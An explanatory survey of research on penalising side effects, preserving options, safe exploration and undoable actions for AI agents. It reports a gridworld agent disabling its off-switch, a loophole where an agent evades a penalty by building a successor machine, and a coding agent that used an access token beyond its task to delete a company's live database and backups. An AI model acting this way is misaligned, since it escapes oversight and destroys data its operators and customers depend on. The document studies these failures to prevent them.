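A designer can also keep an agent's task the same and penalise the agent for destroying options. The agent then maximises its task reward minus λ times the penalty, where a larger λ makes it more cautious. Every such penalty needs a baseline, a situation to compare with the one the agent has brought about.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues showed how much the baseline matters in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018). In one of their gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In another, a belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent has an unrelated job to do.

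| Baseline | What the penalty compares with | Vase | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | Agent rescues it | Agent stops the person from eating it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Agent rescues it, then puts it back to break | Agent leaves it alone |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Agent rescues it | Agent leaves it alone |

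Putting the vase back is called offsetting. The agent has already collected its reward, and the vase would have broken under the inaction baseline, so letting it break brings the world closer to that baseline. Taking the sushi is interference. The agent stops the sushi from being eaten because that would be a change from the starting state, even though somebody else would be responsible for it.

#### Relative reachability

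Krakovna and colleagues' penalty measures how many states have become harder to reach than they would be from the baseline:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × the sum over all states x of max(0, R(b; x) − R(s; x)).

Here s is the current state, b is the baseline state and |S| is the number of states. If the agent needs at least n steps to get from s to x, the reachability R(s; x) is γⁿ. It is 0 if the agent can never reach x.

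In a third gridworld, a box blocks the agent's way. The quickest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer route pushes it to one side. The agent can push it back from there but ends up on the other side of the box, so neither route lets it restore the starting state exactly. A penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline is therefore the same for both routes. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for the corner route because that route makes more states unreachable, so the agent takes the longer one.

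Suppose the agent could originally reach 100 arrangements and travel time doesn't matter. If the side position rules out 10 of them and the corner rules out 60, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.6.

The formula counts every state equally, including ones nobody cares about. It also requires a list of all states and the distances between them, which is impossible to compile in most real environments.

#### Attainable utility preservation

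Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli replaced states with goals in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They gave the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which could be random, and penalised any change in how well it could do on them:

penalty(s, a) = the sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now, and "nothing" means skipping its turn, which serves as a stepwise baseline. The vertical bars make gains count as much as losses. If the agent could still earn 10 points after skipping its turn, an action that lowers this to 7 and one that raises it to 13 each have a penalty of 3.

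The researchers penalised gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent can gain ability by escaping control. In one of their gridworlds, the agent will be switched off after two steps unless it disables an off-switch. Disabling the switch lets it earn more on almost any auxiliary goal, so the penalty is large. The agent penalised for both gains and losses left the switch alone, while a version penalised only for losses disabled it.

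The same feature can discourage harmless self-protection. Suppose the can-collecting robot has one step of battery power left. If it skips a turn, it will earn nothing on its auxiliary goals, but if it recharges, it can earn 5 points on each. The penalty for recharging is therefore the same as the penalty for disabling an off-switch that would have taken away 5 points on each goal. If λ is high enough, the robot will let its battery run flat. Recharging earlier would bring a smaller penalty, because skipping one turn would then make little difference to the points it could earn.

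In 2020, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a loophole that lets an agent avoid the penalty by incapacitating itself. The agent could build a second machine to pursue its goal, then weaken itself until its own ability matched the baseline. The penalty would stay low because it depends only on what the original agent can achieve, so it would not restrict the second machine.

The method has worked outside tiny gridworlds. In 2020, Turner and colleagues tried it in SafeLife, a set of larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells change by simple rules. With just one randomly generated auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects.

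#### Future tasks

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a bonus for staying able to do whatever somebody might ask of it next. At each step before its current task ends, the bonus is

β(1 − γ) × the sum over i of F(i)Vᵢ(s),

where F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i, Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do it from state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. An agent that breaks a vase loses the part of the bonus that came from tasks involving an intact vase.

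On its own, this bonus encourages interference. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer do any task that needs it, so it has a reason to stop the meal. The researchers' solution was to count a future task only if an imaginary agent that had followed the baseline could do it too. In an environment without randomness, where each task is to reach some goal state, this replaces Vᵢ(s) with

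min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(b)).

If the agent is three steps from a goal and the imaginary agent is five, the task counts for γ⁵. If the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, Vᵢ(b) is zero, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. The agent with this baseline left the sushi alone. Krakovna and colleagues proved that the baseline removes the incentive to interfere, but only in environments without randomness.

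No baseline determines which effects an agent should undo. Suppose a robot opens a gate to bring in a crate. Under a stepwise baseline, doing nothing once the gate is open leaves it open, so the robot has no reason to shut it. The inaction baseline would give the robot a reason to shut the gate, but it also gives the agent that took the vase off the belt a reason to put it back. People want the gate shut and the vase left off the belt, but neither preference is part of either baseline.

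### Counting other people's options

Relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task bonus all measure what the agent can do. They protect people only when the agent's options overlap with theirs. If a robot installs a warehouse lock that only it can open, it loses almost nothing by any of these measures, but everyone else is shut out.

A designer can include others when measuring an agent's options. In one of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' simulations, the agent used a lever to control a fence that confined a pet, and the pet's position was part of the state. When only the agent's action entropy counted, the fence was open about half the time. When the unpredictability of the results counted equally, the agent left the fence open almost all the time, giving up most of its own use of the lever. The agent was responding to the pet's unpredictability, so it would have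 had no reason to free a pet that always sat still.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to increase the programmer's empowerment. Predictable code leaves a programmer little to decide, so they taught the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. To find that point in existing programs, they used a language model to estimate the probability of each stretch of code, and kept the longest stretch whose probability was above a threshold. If each piece of text has a 90% chance of following the last and the threshold is 50%, the assistant should write six pieces, because a seventh would lower the probability of the whole stretch to about 48%.

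In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. These results support having the assistant stop at decision points. They are weaker evidence about empowerment itself, since the method uses predictability as a proxy for it.

Maximising a person's empowerment can also fail to help them achieve their goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and a robot that can offer one of two interfaces for three steps. The first has seven switches unrelated to the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which gives eight choices per step and an empowerment of 3 × log₂ 8, or 9 bits. The second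 lets the person achieve any of the four goals, but its empowerment is only about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore offer the switches.

They compare empowerment with "individual power", a measure from earlier work by Heitzig and Potham that asks how likely the person would be to achieve each goal if they tried:

individual power = log₂ of the sum over goals g of C(g)^ζ.

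C(g) is the probability of success, and the designer can choose to make later successes count for less. A larger ζ gives more weight to goals the person can achieve reliably. With the helpful interface all four probabilities are 1, so individual power is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, while with the switches they are all 0 and individual power is minus infinity. The robot doesn't need information about which goal the person has, but somebody has to supply the list of goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one.

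That list may change. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI system can change what people intend, even if it is truthful and doesn't seek power. They want designers to treat preserving human agency as a separate objective from carrying out people's wishes. If a system kept all four goals within reach but persuaded the person to consider only one, it would still get the maximum score for individual power.

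## Learning to stay where recovery is possible

A penalty for losing options makes traps less attractive, but an agent will still enter one if the task reward is high enough. Other methods forbid actions from which the agent might not recover. An agent that tries every action will eventually take a fatal one, so these methods have to identify dangerous actions in advance.

### The viability kernel

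The viability kernel is the set of all states from which some course of action keeps the system within its constraints forever. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) credits the idea to the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, who described it in 1991.

Suppose a cart runs on a track with five positions and a drop beyond the fifth. At position 1 it can stay or move to 2. At positions 2 and 3 it can move one place either way. At position 4 the track is so steep that the cart rolls to 5 whatever its motor does, and then over the edge. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) computes a kernel by repeatedly removing moves that lead out of the set, and then states with no moves left.

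| Pass | Positions at the start | Removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | Its only move goes over the edge |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | Its only move goes to 5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | None | The cart can still go back from 3 to 2 |

The kernel is positions 1, 2 and 3, and the cart stays safe as long as it never moves from 3 to 4. A rule that checks only the next position would allow that move, because the cart is still on the track at 4.

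*Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) explains that the procedure always ends when the number of states is finite. But real carts have continuous positions and speeds, so engineers usually divide these values into a grid. According to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), a kernel computed on a grid can include unsafe states. That paper's method is conservative however coarse the grid is.

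Chance can also shrink the kernel. If the cart rolls forward in 1% of its attempts to back away from position 3, that position drops out of the kernel, because no policy is certain to keep the cart safe from there. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) defines a kernel that includes every state from which some policy respects the constraints with at least a chosen probability. If that probability were set at 99%, position 3 would remain in the kernel.

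A robot can stay viable without being able to recover. If its only constraint is to stay in one piece, the viability kernel includes a smooth-walled pit it can't climb out of, because it can lie there intact forever.

### Requiring a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, add the missing requirement. Their agent may explore only if it would probably be able to get home whenever somebody recalled it. An exploration policy πₒ is "δ-safe" if there is a return policy πᵣ such that

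E[probability that πᵣ gets the agent from S_T back to s₀] ≥ δ.

Here s₀ is the home state, T is the random time of the recall, and S_T is where the agent is at that time. E averages over the possible journeys and the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. If δ is 0.9, a model helicopter learning to fly must have at least a 90% chance of getting back when its fuel runs low.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known fast method works in every case. They instead use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, which replaces the uncertain world with an average one and subtracts a correction for uncertainty. In their terrain experiments, the correction for a move that has probability p of being possible is 2p(1 − p), which is zero if the move is certain to work or certain to fail and 0.5 if the odds are even. They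 found that this correction was about twice as large as it needed to be, so the agent sometimes rejects journeys that are safe enough.

The method was tested on a simulated rover in a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured by the fall in entropy.

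| Required safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the other rovers learned more than twice as much. In this terrain, some caution made exploration more productive as well as safer. But the algorithm makes a new plan after every step and treats the rover's current position as home. The safety level therefore applies to each plan separately, and the risks can add up over a long journey.

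### Limiting how often an agent tries an action

In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) limit dangerous actions instead of forbidding them. They define a dead end as a state from which every continuation ends badly. They note that the agent receives a signal when it reaches the bad ending, but may have entered the dead end much earlier without any signal.

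Their "security condition" limits the probability π(s, a) with which the agent chooses action a in state s. If the action has probability λ of leading to a dead end, the limit is

π(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ.

An action with a 90% chance of leading to a dead end may therefore get at most 10% of the choices. The agent doesn't know λ, so it learns a second value function, Q_D, from a separate reward of −1 for a bad ending and 0 for everything else. It then applies the limit

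π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a).

If an action leads to a dead end 30% of the time and is otherwise safe, its Q_D is −0.3 and the limit is 70%.

This rule reduces the time an agent wastes in dead ends, but it doesn't ensure survival. If an action has a 50% chance of leading to a dead end, the rule still lets the agent choose it half the time, which gives the agent a 25% chance of trapping itself on each visit to that state. The rule suits games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, one of the tests that Fatemi and colleagues used, because the agent can start again after it dies.

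*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) applies the idea to medical treatment and shows what happens when learning is incomplete. If the learned value of a dead end is −0.8 instead of −1, the limit becomes 1 − 0.8λ, so the agent could choose, up to 20% of the time, an action that is certain to lead to a dead end.

### Learning to reset

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train an agent to undo its work as well as do it. The agent has a forward policy, which learns the task, and a reset policy, which learns to return to the starting state. Training works as follows:

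1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The reset policy's value function estimates how well the agent could get back to the start after taking it.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold, Q_min, the agent does not take the action, and the reset policy takes over. Otherwise, the agent goes ahead.
4. When the forward attempt ends, the reset policy tries to return the agent to the start.
5. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, the agent calls for a manual reset.

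If the reset policy gets a reward of 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, its value function estimates the probability that a reset will work. As the reset policy improves, these estimates rise and the forward policy can go further from the start.

Value estimates for unfamiliar states can be badly wrong, so Eysenbach and colleagues normally train 20 value networks and stop the forward policy if any network's estimate falls below the threshold. With only one network, an agent failed to learn to push a puck to a target and still needed many manual resets.

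With the full method, the puck-pushing agent eventually matched a standard learner's reward while using half as many manual resets. A simulated running robot on a cliff used about a tenth as many as the standard learner and earned more reward. But the standard learner was manually reset after every episode, so some of the reduction came from automating routine resets rather than from avoiding traps. Changing the threshold, Q_min, better tests whether the agent avoids traps. Raising it to 80, on a scale that runs to 100, reduced the puck-pushing agent's manual resets by a third and barely affected its reward.

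The reset policy can also learn a useful skill. In one task, the forward policy removed a peg from a hole and the reset policy put it back. Early in training, the method stopped the forward policy when the peg was only a short distance from the hole, so the reset policy practised on easy cases first. The reset policy learned to insert the peg, while an agent that always started with the peg outside the hole never did. All of these experiments were simulations.

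### Learning which state comes first

An agent can also look for irreversible changes in recordings of its own behaviour by checking whether two states always appear in the same order. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) gives the example of a glass that falls off a table and shatters. The glass is on the table before it is on the floor in every recording, whereas a rubber ball that bounces back up is on the table first about as often as it is on the floor first.

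Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, turn this into a method that doesn't require anyone to label the recordings. They take pairs of nearby observations from the recordings, shuffle each pair and train a neural network to predict which observation came first. They treat a change as irreversible if the network gives one order a probability close to one, and as reversible if the probability is about one half.

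To score an action, they estimate the probability φ̄ that the state before the action appears later in a run than the state the action leads to. They prove that

φ ≤ 2φ̄,

where φ is the probability that the agent, following its current policy, will return to the earlier state. A score of 0.1 therefore means the agent has at most a 20% chance of returning.

A different policy might do better, and the result that covers other policies is much weaker. Ferret describes a position in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban that takes 17 moves to undo. If an agent chooses at random between four moves, its score for an action would have to fall below about 3 in 100 billion for the general result to prove that no policy can undo the action within 17 moves. No network could estimate such a small probability reliably, so the support for the method has to come from experiments.

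Grinsztajn and colleagues used the scores in two ways. Reversibility-Aware Exploration subtracts a penalty from the reward for an irreversible action, so the agent can still take the action if the benefit outweighs the penalty. Reversibility-Aware Control rejects any action whose score is below a threshold and makes the agent choose again.

They tested the control version on a cart that had to balance a pole for up to 50,000 steps. They trained the filter on random behaviour that lasted only about 20 steps on average. With a threshold of 0.4, an agent that proposed random actions kept the pole up for all 50,000 steps, while two standard learning algorithms lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. In another test, an agent had to reach a goal without spoiling the grass around a stone path. With the filter, it learned more slowly but never stepped on the grass during training.

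In Sokoban, pushing a box into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. About 1% of actions are irreversible, and Ferret estimates that about half of all levels require at least one. Grinsztajn and colleagues therefore used the penalty instead of the filter. The penalty improved a standard agent's performance, and the agent eventually solved all 1,000 levels consistently.

A habit can look like an irreversible change. If a robot always visits its charger before the loading bay, the network may classify the move as irreversible, even though the door is open and the robot could return. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by using agents whose behaviour is partly random and changes as they learn. *Learning to Undo* (2025) uses the same kind of estimate to judge whether actions are reversible.

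### Learning to recover

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, don't require the agent to return to its starting state. A recovery policy only has to steer it back to somewhere reasonably safe. A network called a safety critic estimates

Q_risk(s, a) = E[γ_riskⁿ],

where n is the number of steps until the agent breaks a constraint, such as by hitting a wall. If it never does, the term counts as zero. The task policy proposes an action, and the agent takes it if Q_risk is no higher than a threshold ε. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses.

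Both the critic and the recovery policy first learn from recordings that include deliberate violations. In an experiment with a surgical robot, the researchers repeatedly steered its arm towards the nearest obstacle, and 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps broke the constraint. During training, the task policy learns from the action it proposed, paired with the result that followed, even if the recovery policy replaced that action. Without this pairing, the task policy rarely succeeded, because it didn't learn what its own proposals led to.

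The researchers scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding 1 to each. Across six simulated tasks, including mazes and picking up a block without toppling others, their method scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best of five earlier safety methods. On the surgical robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles, it scored three times higher. That experiment included only one of the earlier safety methods and an agent with no constraints, with three runs of each.

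The settings help explain some of the failures. In the maze task, γ_risk was 0.5 and the threshold ε was 0.15. A crash that is certain to happen in two steps has a risk of 0.25, but one that is certain in three steps has a risk of only 0.125, which is below the threshold. The recovery policy might therefore take over too late to prevent a crash. In the version that recovers without a model of its surroundings, the recovery policy was already in control in about 83% of the maze violations but in none of the surgical robot's, where the critic had failed to recognise the danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that an agent that recognises danger but can't escape could call a person. *When to Ask for Help* trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states for this purpose.

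The safety critic can also be too cautious, because it estimates the risk under the agent's current policy. A safe state may look like a dead end just because the agent hasn't learned how to behave there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) estimates the risk under the safest possible policy instead. This risk is zero in a safe state. In a dead end that leads to failure within H steps, it is at least γ^(H − 1), or about 0.39 if γ is 0.9 and H is 10. Any threshold between those values separates safe states from dead ends, if the agent has learned to estimate the risk accurately.

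### Recognising a trap without entering it

All the learned methods need some experience of failure. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a manual reset. Recovery RL moves some of these failures into a supervised session before training. The network that orders observations can learn directly only about states in its recordings, so it must extrapolate to any trap that no run has entered.

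Suppose a warehouse robot has crossed a hundred sound floorboards and returned from all of them. The next board is rotten but looks the same. A method that scores boards by their appearance will give it the same score as the others, and the robot will fall through. More practice on sound boards would only increase the method's confidence in that score.

The problem is easier if the agent can examine a danger from a distance. The Mars rover could measure the height of nearby ground before driving onto it, and Moldovan and Abbeel say this kind of advance learning is critical for safety. A warehouse robot might need a sensor that tests whether a board will bear its weight.

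### When the planned way back doesn't exist

Moldovan and Abbeel describe a case in which the agent knows that a way back exists but not what it is. For instance, suppose a robot can ride down into a valley with two lifts, one of which is broken and would trap it. The robot can't tell them apart, and each is equally likely to be the broken one. There is always a way home, but the robot has only a 50% chance of choosing it. The definition of δ-safety handles this correctly because it requires a single return policy, which the agent has to follow without knowing which lift works.

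Averaging over possible worlds can produce a similar mistake. Suppose a button that calls a lift either always works or never works, with equal probability. In the average model, each press has a separate 50% chance of success, so ten presses appear to give the robot a 99.9% chance of getting home, but the true chance is 50% however often it presses. When Moldovan and Abbeel applied their safety requirement to the average model without the correction for uncertainty, the Mars rover did as badly as it did with no requirement, even at a safety level of 0.98.

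An agent may also register that it has returned to its starting state when it hasn't. In simulation, Eysenbach and colleagues could measure the distance to that state directly, but a real robot has to estimate it from its sensors. A robot that cracks a glass and puts it back on the shelf will count this as a successful reset if its camera can't detect the crack.

### Reversible actions can still do harm

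A robot that parks in front of a fire exit can always drive away, so parking there is reversible. But if a fire starts before the robot moves, people may be unable to get out. None of the methods based on returning to an earlier state would stop the robot from parking there without a separate constraint.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) found that a simulated Mars rover needed both to avoid unsafe ground and to check that it had a way back. A rover that only avoided unsafe ground soon had no safe path to its next target. One that only checked for a way back treated every location as reachable, including unsafe ones. A rover that did both explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach.

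Returning to the starting state can be harmful, as it was for the person whose sushi the agent took away. If a person moves a crate while a robot is working, a reset policy meant to restore the original layout may put the crate back.

Eysenbach and colleagues point out that their method also treats every manual reset as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. They suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty. The designer would then have to decide in advance how bad each kind of failure is.

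## Undo, approval and abstention in tool-using agents

A robot often has to learn from experience which of its actions it can undo. For an agent that acts through software, programmers largely decide this in advance, such as whether a deleted file goes to a recycle bin or whether a customer can cancel a booking. They can also make the agent ask a person before it acts, or train it to hold back when something is wrong.

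### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a Texas company, makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

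Most of the details come from the company's founder, Jer Crane. According to his post, as reported in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, the agent was doing a routine task when it found a credential that didn't match. It then found an access token elsewhere in the system and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. The AI Incident Database adds that the task involved a staging environment, which developers use for testing. In a copy of the post on Readwise, Crane writes that PocketOS had created the token for routine work on domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. Railway's system didn't require confirmation. It also stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and PocketOS's newest recoverable backup was three months old.

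Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. A reply in a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, attributes the recovery to a snapshot on Railway's side. PocketOS could not have counted on such a recovery. In another thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told a customer who had lost a volume on April 13 that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel the deletion. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

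The deletion destroyed the company's options but left the agent's almost untouched. Some rental businesses couldn't find records for customers who had come to collect their cars. Meanwhile, the agent kept running and wrote an explanation in which it said it had guessed instead of checking, though a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. If the volume had held the agent's program and memory, the agent would have ended its own run. A token with narrower permissions, a delayed deletion and a backup stored elsewhere would have helped in either case.

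### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study what happens when a user changes the instructions while an agent is still working. They sort actions by what the agent can do about them afterwards:

- An idempotent action leaves the world unchanged, such as reading a file or searching a database.
- A reversible action has an exact inverse. An agent that creates a file can delete it.
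- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. An agent can send a correction after a mistaken email, or cancel a ticket for a fee.
- An irreversible action has no affordable remedy. Deleting the only copy of some data is an example.

The name of the first class, "idempotent", is slightly misleading. Zhai and colleagues formally define an idempotent action in the usual computing sense, as one that has no further effect when repeated. Switching a setting on fits that definition, but it still changes the setting the first time, and whether an action needs undoing depends on whether it changed anything.

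Their "irreversibility cost principle" concerns actions that conflict with the new instructions. An idempotent action needs no undoing, and a reversible one costs only as much as its inverse, which is usually little. A compensable action always costs something to put right, and an irreversible one prevents the agent from fully satisfying the new instructions. The principle follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, a more capable model can't unsend an email, but an email service that held each message for a minute would make the mistake reversible for that minute. A better planner can still help by leaving steps that are hard or impossible to undo until last.

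Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

ρ = (number of available tools that are idempotent or reversible) / (number of available tools).

They conclude that a run of n actions contains, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions with an unavoidable cost. With ρ = 0.8 and n = 50, that is at least 10 actions.

This conclusion depends on how often the agent uses each tool, because the ratio counts tools and the result counts actions. It holds if the agent uses all its tools equally often. Suppose an agent has eight harmless tools and two costly ones, a ratio of 0.8. If it looks things up 49 times and then sends one email, it has taken one costly action, rather than the ten expected under equal use. The cost also arises only if the user's later instructions conflict with the action. If one costly action in five conflicted, ten of them would incur the cost twice on average.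 The ratio therefore measures an agent's exposure to such costs, but is a poor guide to the costs it will actually incur.

Zhai and colleagues built a program, the Revision Absorber, that finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with a user's new instructions. It keeps all the work before that action, reverses or compensates for later actions, and plans again. In one run, the user replaced an indoor dinner with an outdoor barbecue. The program kept eight steps, compensated for one and continued.

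They prove that this is the cheapest point to return to, provided that going back further never costs less. But the proof only compares different points in the run. If the agent had booked a hotel after sending the dinner invitation, the program would cancel the hotel along with everything else after the invitation, even if the guests still needed the hotel. Undoing only the invitation could be cheaper.

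In tests with simulated tools and the model DeepSeek-V3, another model scored the results from 1 to 5. The program averaged 3.07, about the same as undoing everything and starting again (3.17), while telling the agent about the change and letting it carry on scored 2.78. The program discarded 0.8 completed actions per run, compared with 11.4 for a full restart, but it processed more text, so it didn't save computing. With a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, the program's advantage over carrying on shrank to 0.03 points.

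### Who can undo the action, and what has happened since

The PocketOS deletion doesn't fit neatly into these four classes. Neither the agent nor PocketOS could reverse it, but Railway could. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) has a separate class for recovery that depends on someone else. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each action between 0 and 1 instead of assigning it a class. The table shows roughly how the three schemes correspond.

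| What is possible afterwards | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing needs undoing | Idempotent | R0 | No score needed |
| The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Reversible | R1 | Up to 1 |
| A further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Compensable | R2 | Between 0 and 1 |
| Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | No separate class | R3 | No separate level |
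| Nothing helps | Irreversible | R4 | 0 |

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for R1. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An activity log that lists every change might meet the first condition but fail the other two.

They gave draft labels to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they put 115 in R4 and 31 in R1. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 ratings in this review, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it.

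Their recovery experiments are more informative because they tested the undo commands by running them and checking the results. In some, an agent edited a file and a person then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the person's work every time. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit, but the merging program left the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line. Similarly, deleting a table that the agent had created made a database look exactly as it had at the start, but also erased a row that someone had added since.

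In Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, the standard way to undo the latest saved change removed a colleague's newer change and left the agent's in place. It also failed to restore the record of an unfinished merge. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered text from a more complex editor. These tests show that a tool's name is not enough to tell whether an agent can undo its effects, but they were small and deliberately chosen, so they don't show how often recovery fails.

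An undo window may also fail in practice. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a Railway customer describes reattaching a deleted volume within the recovery period and still being unable to access the data. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* advises customers to practise restoring their backups and calls a backup that nobody has restored "unverified".

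### Scoring an action before the agent takes it

POLAR checks each call that would change something before the agent makes it. A person first writes down which tools can reverse or compensate for which others. The program then looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed call. A step that restores the earlier state scores w, the author's confidence in that entry. A compensating step scores

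w × (1 − loss),

where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee. With a confidence of 0.9, a loss of 0.1 gives a score of 0.81 and a loss of 0.2 gives 0.72. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the program blocks the call if that is below 0.80.

Scoring a sequence by its weakest step means that one irreversible step always blocks the whole sequence, but small losses don't accumulate in the score. Twenty compensating steps at 0.81 each still score 0.81, although the user would pay twenty fees.

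Kang and colleagues tried the method with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 points, where 1 is a perfect score. Scores on the shop tasks mostly fell, by as much as 0.24 points. The program often blocked returns and exchanges in those tasks, even though customers may legitimately request them.

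Another test casts doubt on whether the reversibility scores caused the gains. Kang and colleagues restricted the program to exact inverses. The airline had none on file, so the program blocked nearly every change. The model they tested gained 0.087 points under this restriction and 0.080 with the full method, so blocking changes alone seems to have been enough to produce the gains. Task scores also don't measure how much harm the program prevented.

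### Compensation, checkpoints and undo agents

Database engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s with operations too long to treat as a single all-or-nothing step. Their solution, the saga, divides the work into steps and pairs each one with a compensating step. If an agent books a flight, then a hotel, and then can't find a car, it cancels the hotel first and the flight second. The reverse order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one, as when a hotel discount requires a flight booking.

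Kang and colleagues describe two systems that apply this idea to language-model agents. In SagaLLM, by Edward Chang and Longling Geng (2025), a language model writes the compensating steps while setting up the workflow, and the system runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS, by Yinfang Chen and colleagues, repairs faults in cloud services. It acts in limited batches and saves a checkpoint for each. A separate undo agent lists the actions in each batch and reverses them if a measure of the fault's severity indicates that it should.

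SagaLLM prepares the remedy for each step in advance, so its designers have a chance to notice when a step has none. STRATUS bases the remedy on what the agent actually did. Both depend on the compensating steps succeeding. If the hotel's free cancellation period has ended by the time the search for a car fails, cancelling will cost more than expected. Kang and colleagues also tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's method, which beat the unprotected agent in seven of the 18 combinations. They caution that this version is not a faithful copy, so the result doesn't establish how well SagaLLM itself performs.

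### What no rollback restores

Some effects remain even when every compensating step works. An agent can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the recipient has still read the first message. If an agent publishes a customer's address, deleting the page doesn't remove the address from the memory or computers of people who saw it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any deliberate disclosure to outsiders in R4, and their rules don't let a company use a backup as a reason to lower that rating.

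Undoing an action doesn't recover lost time either. Railway recovered PocketOS's data, but the rental businesses had already dealt with customers without it. Zhai and colleagues leave the time and computing already used out of their model because no choice of rollback can recover them. This is reasonable for choosing a rollback point, but it understates the loss an action causes. If an agent takes six hours to restore a hospital's records, the staff have to work without them in the meantime.

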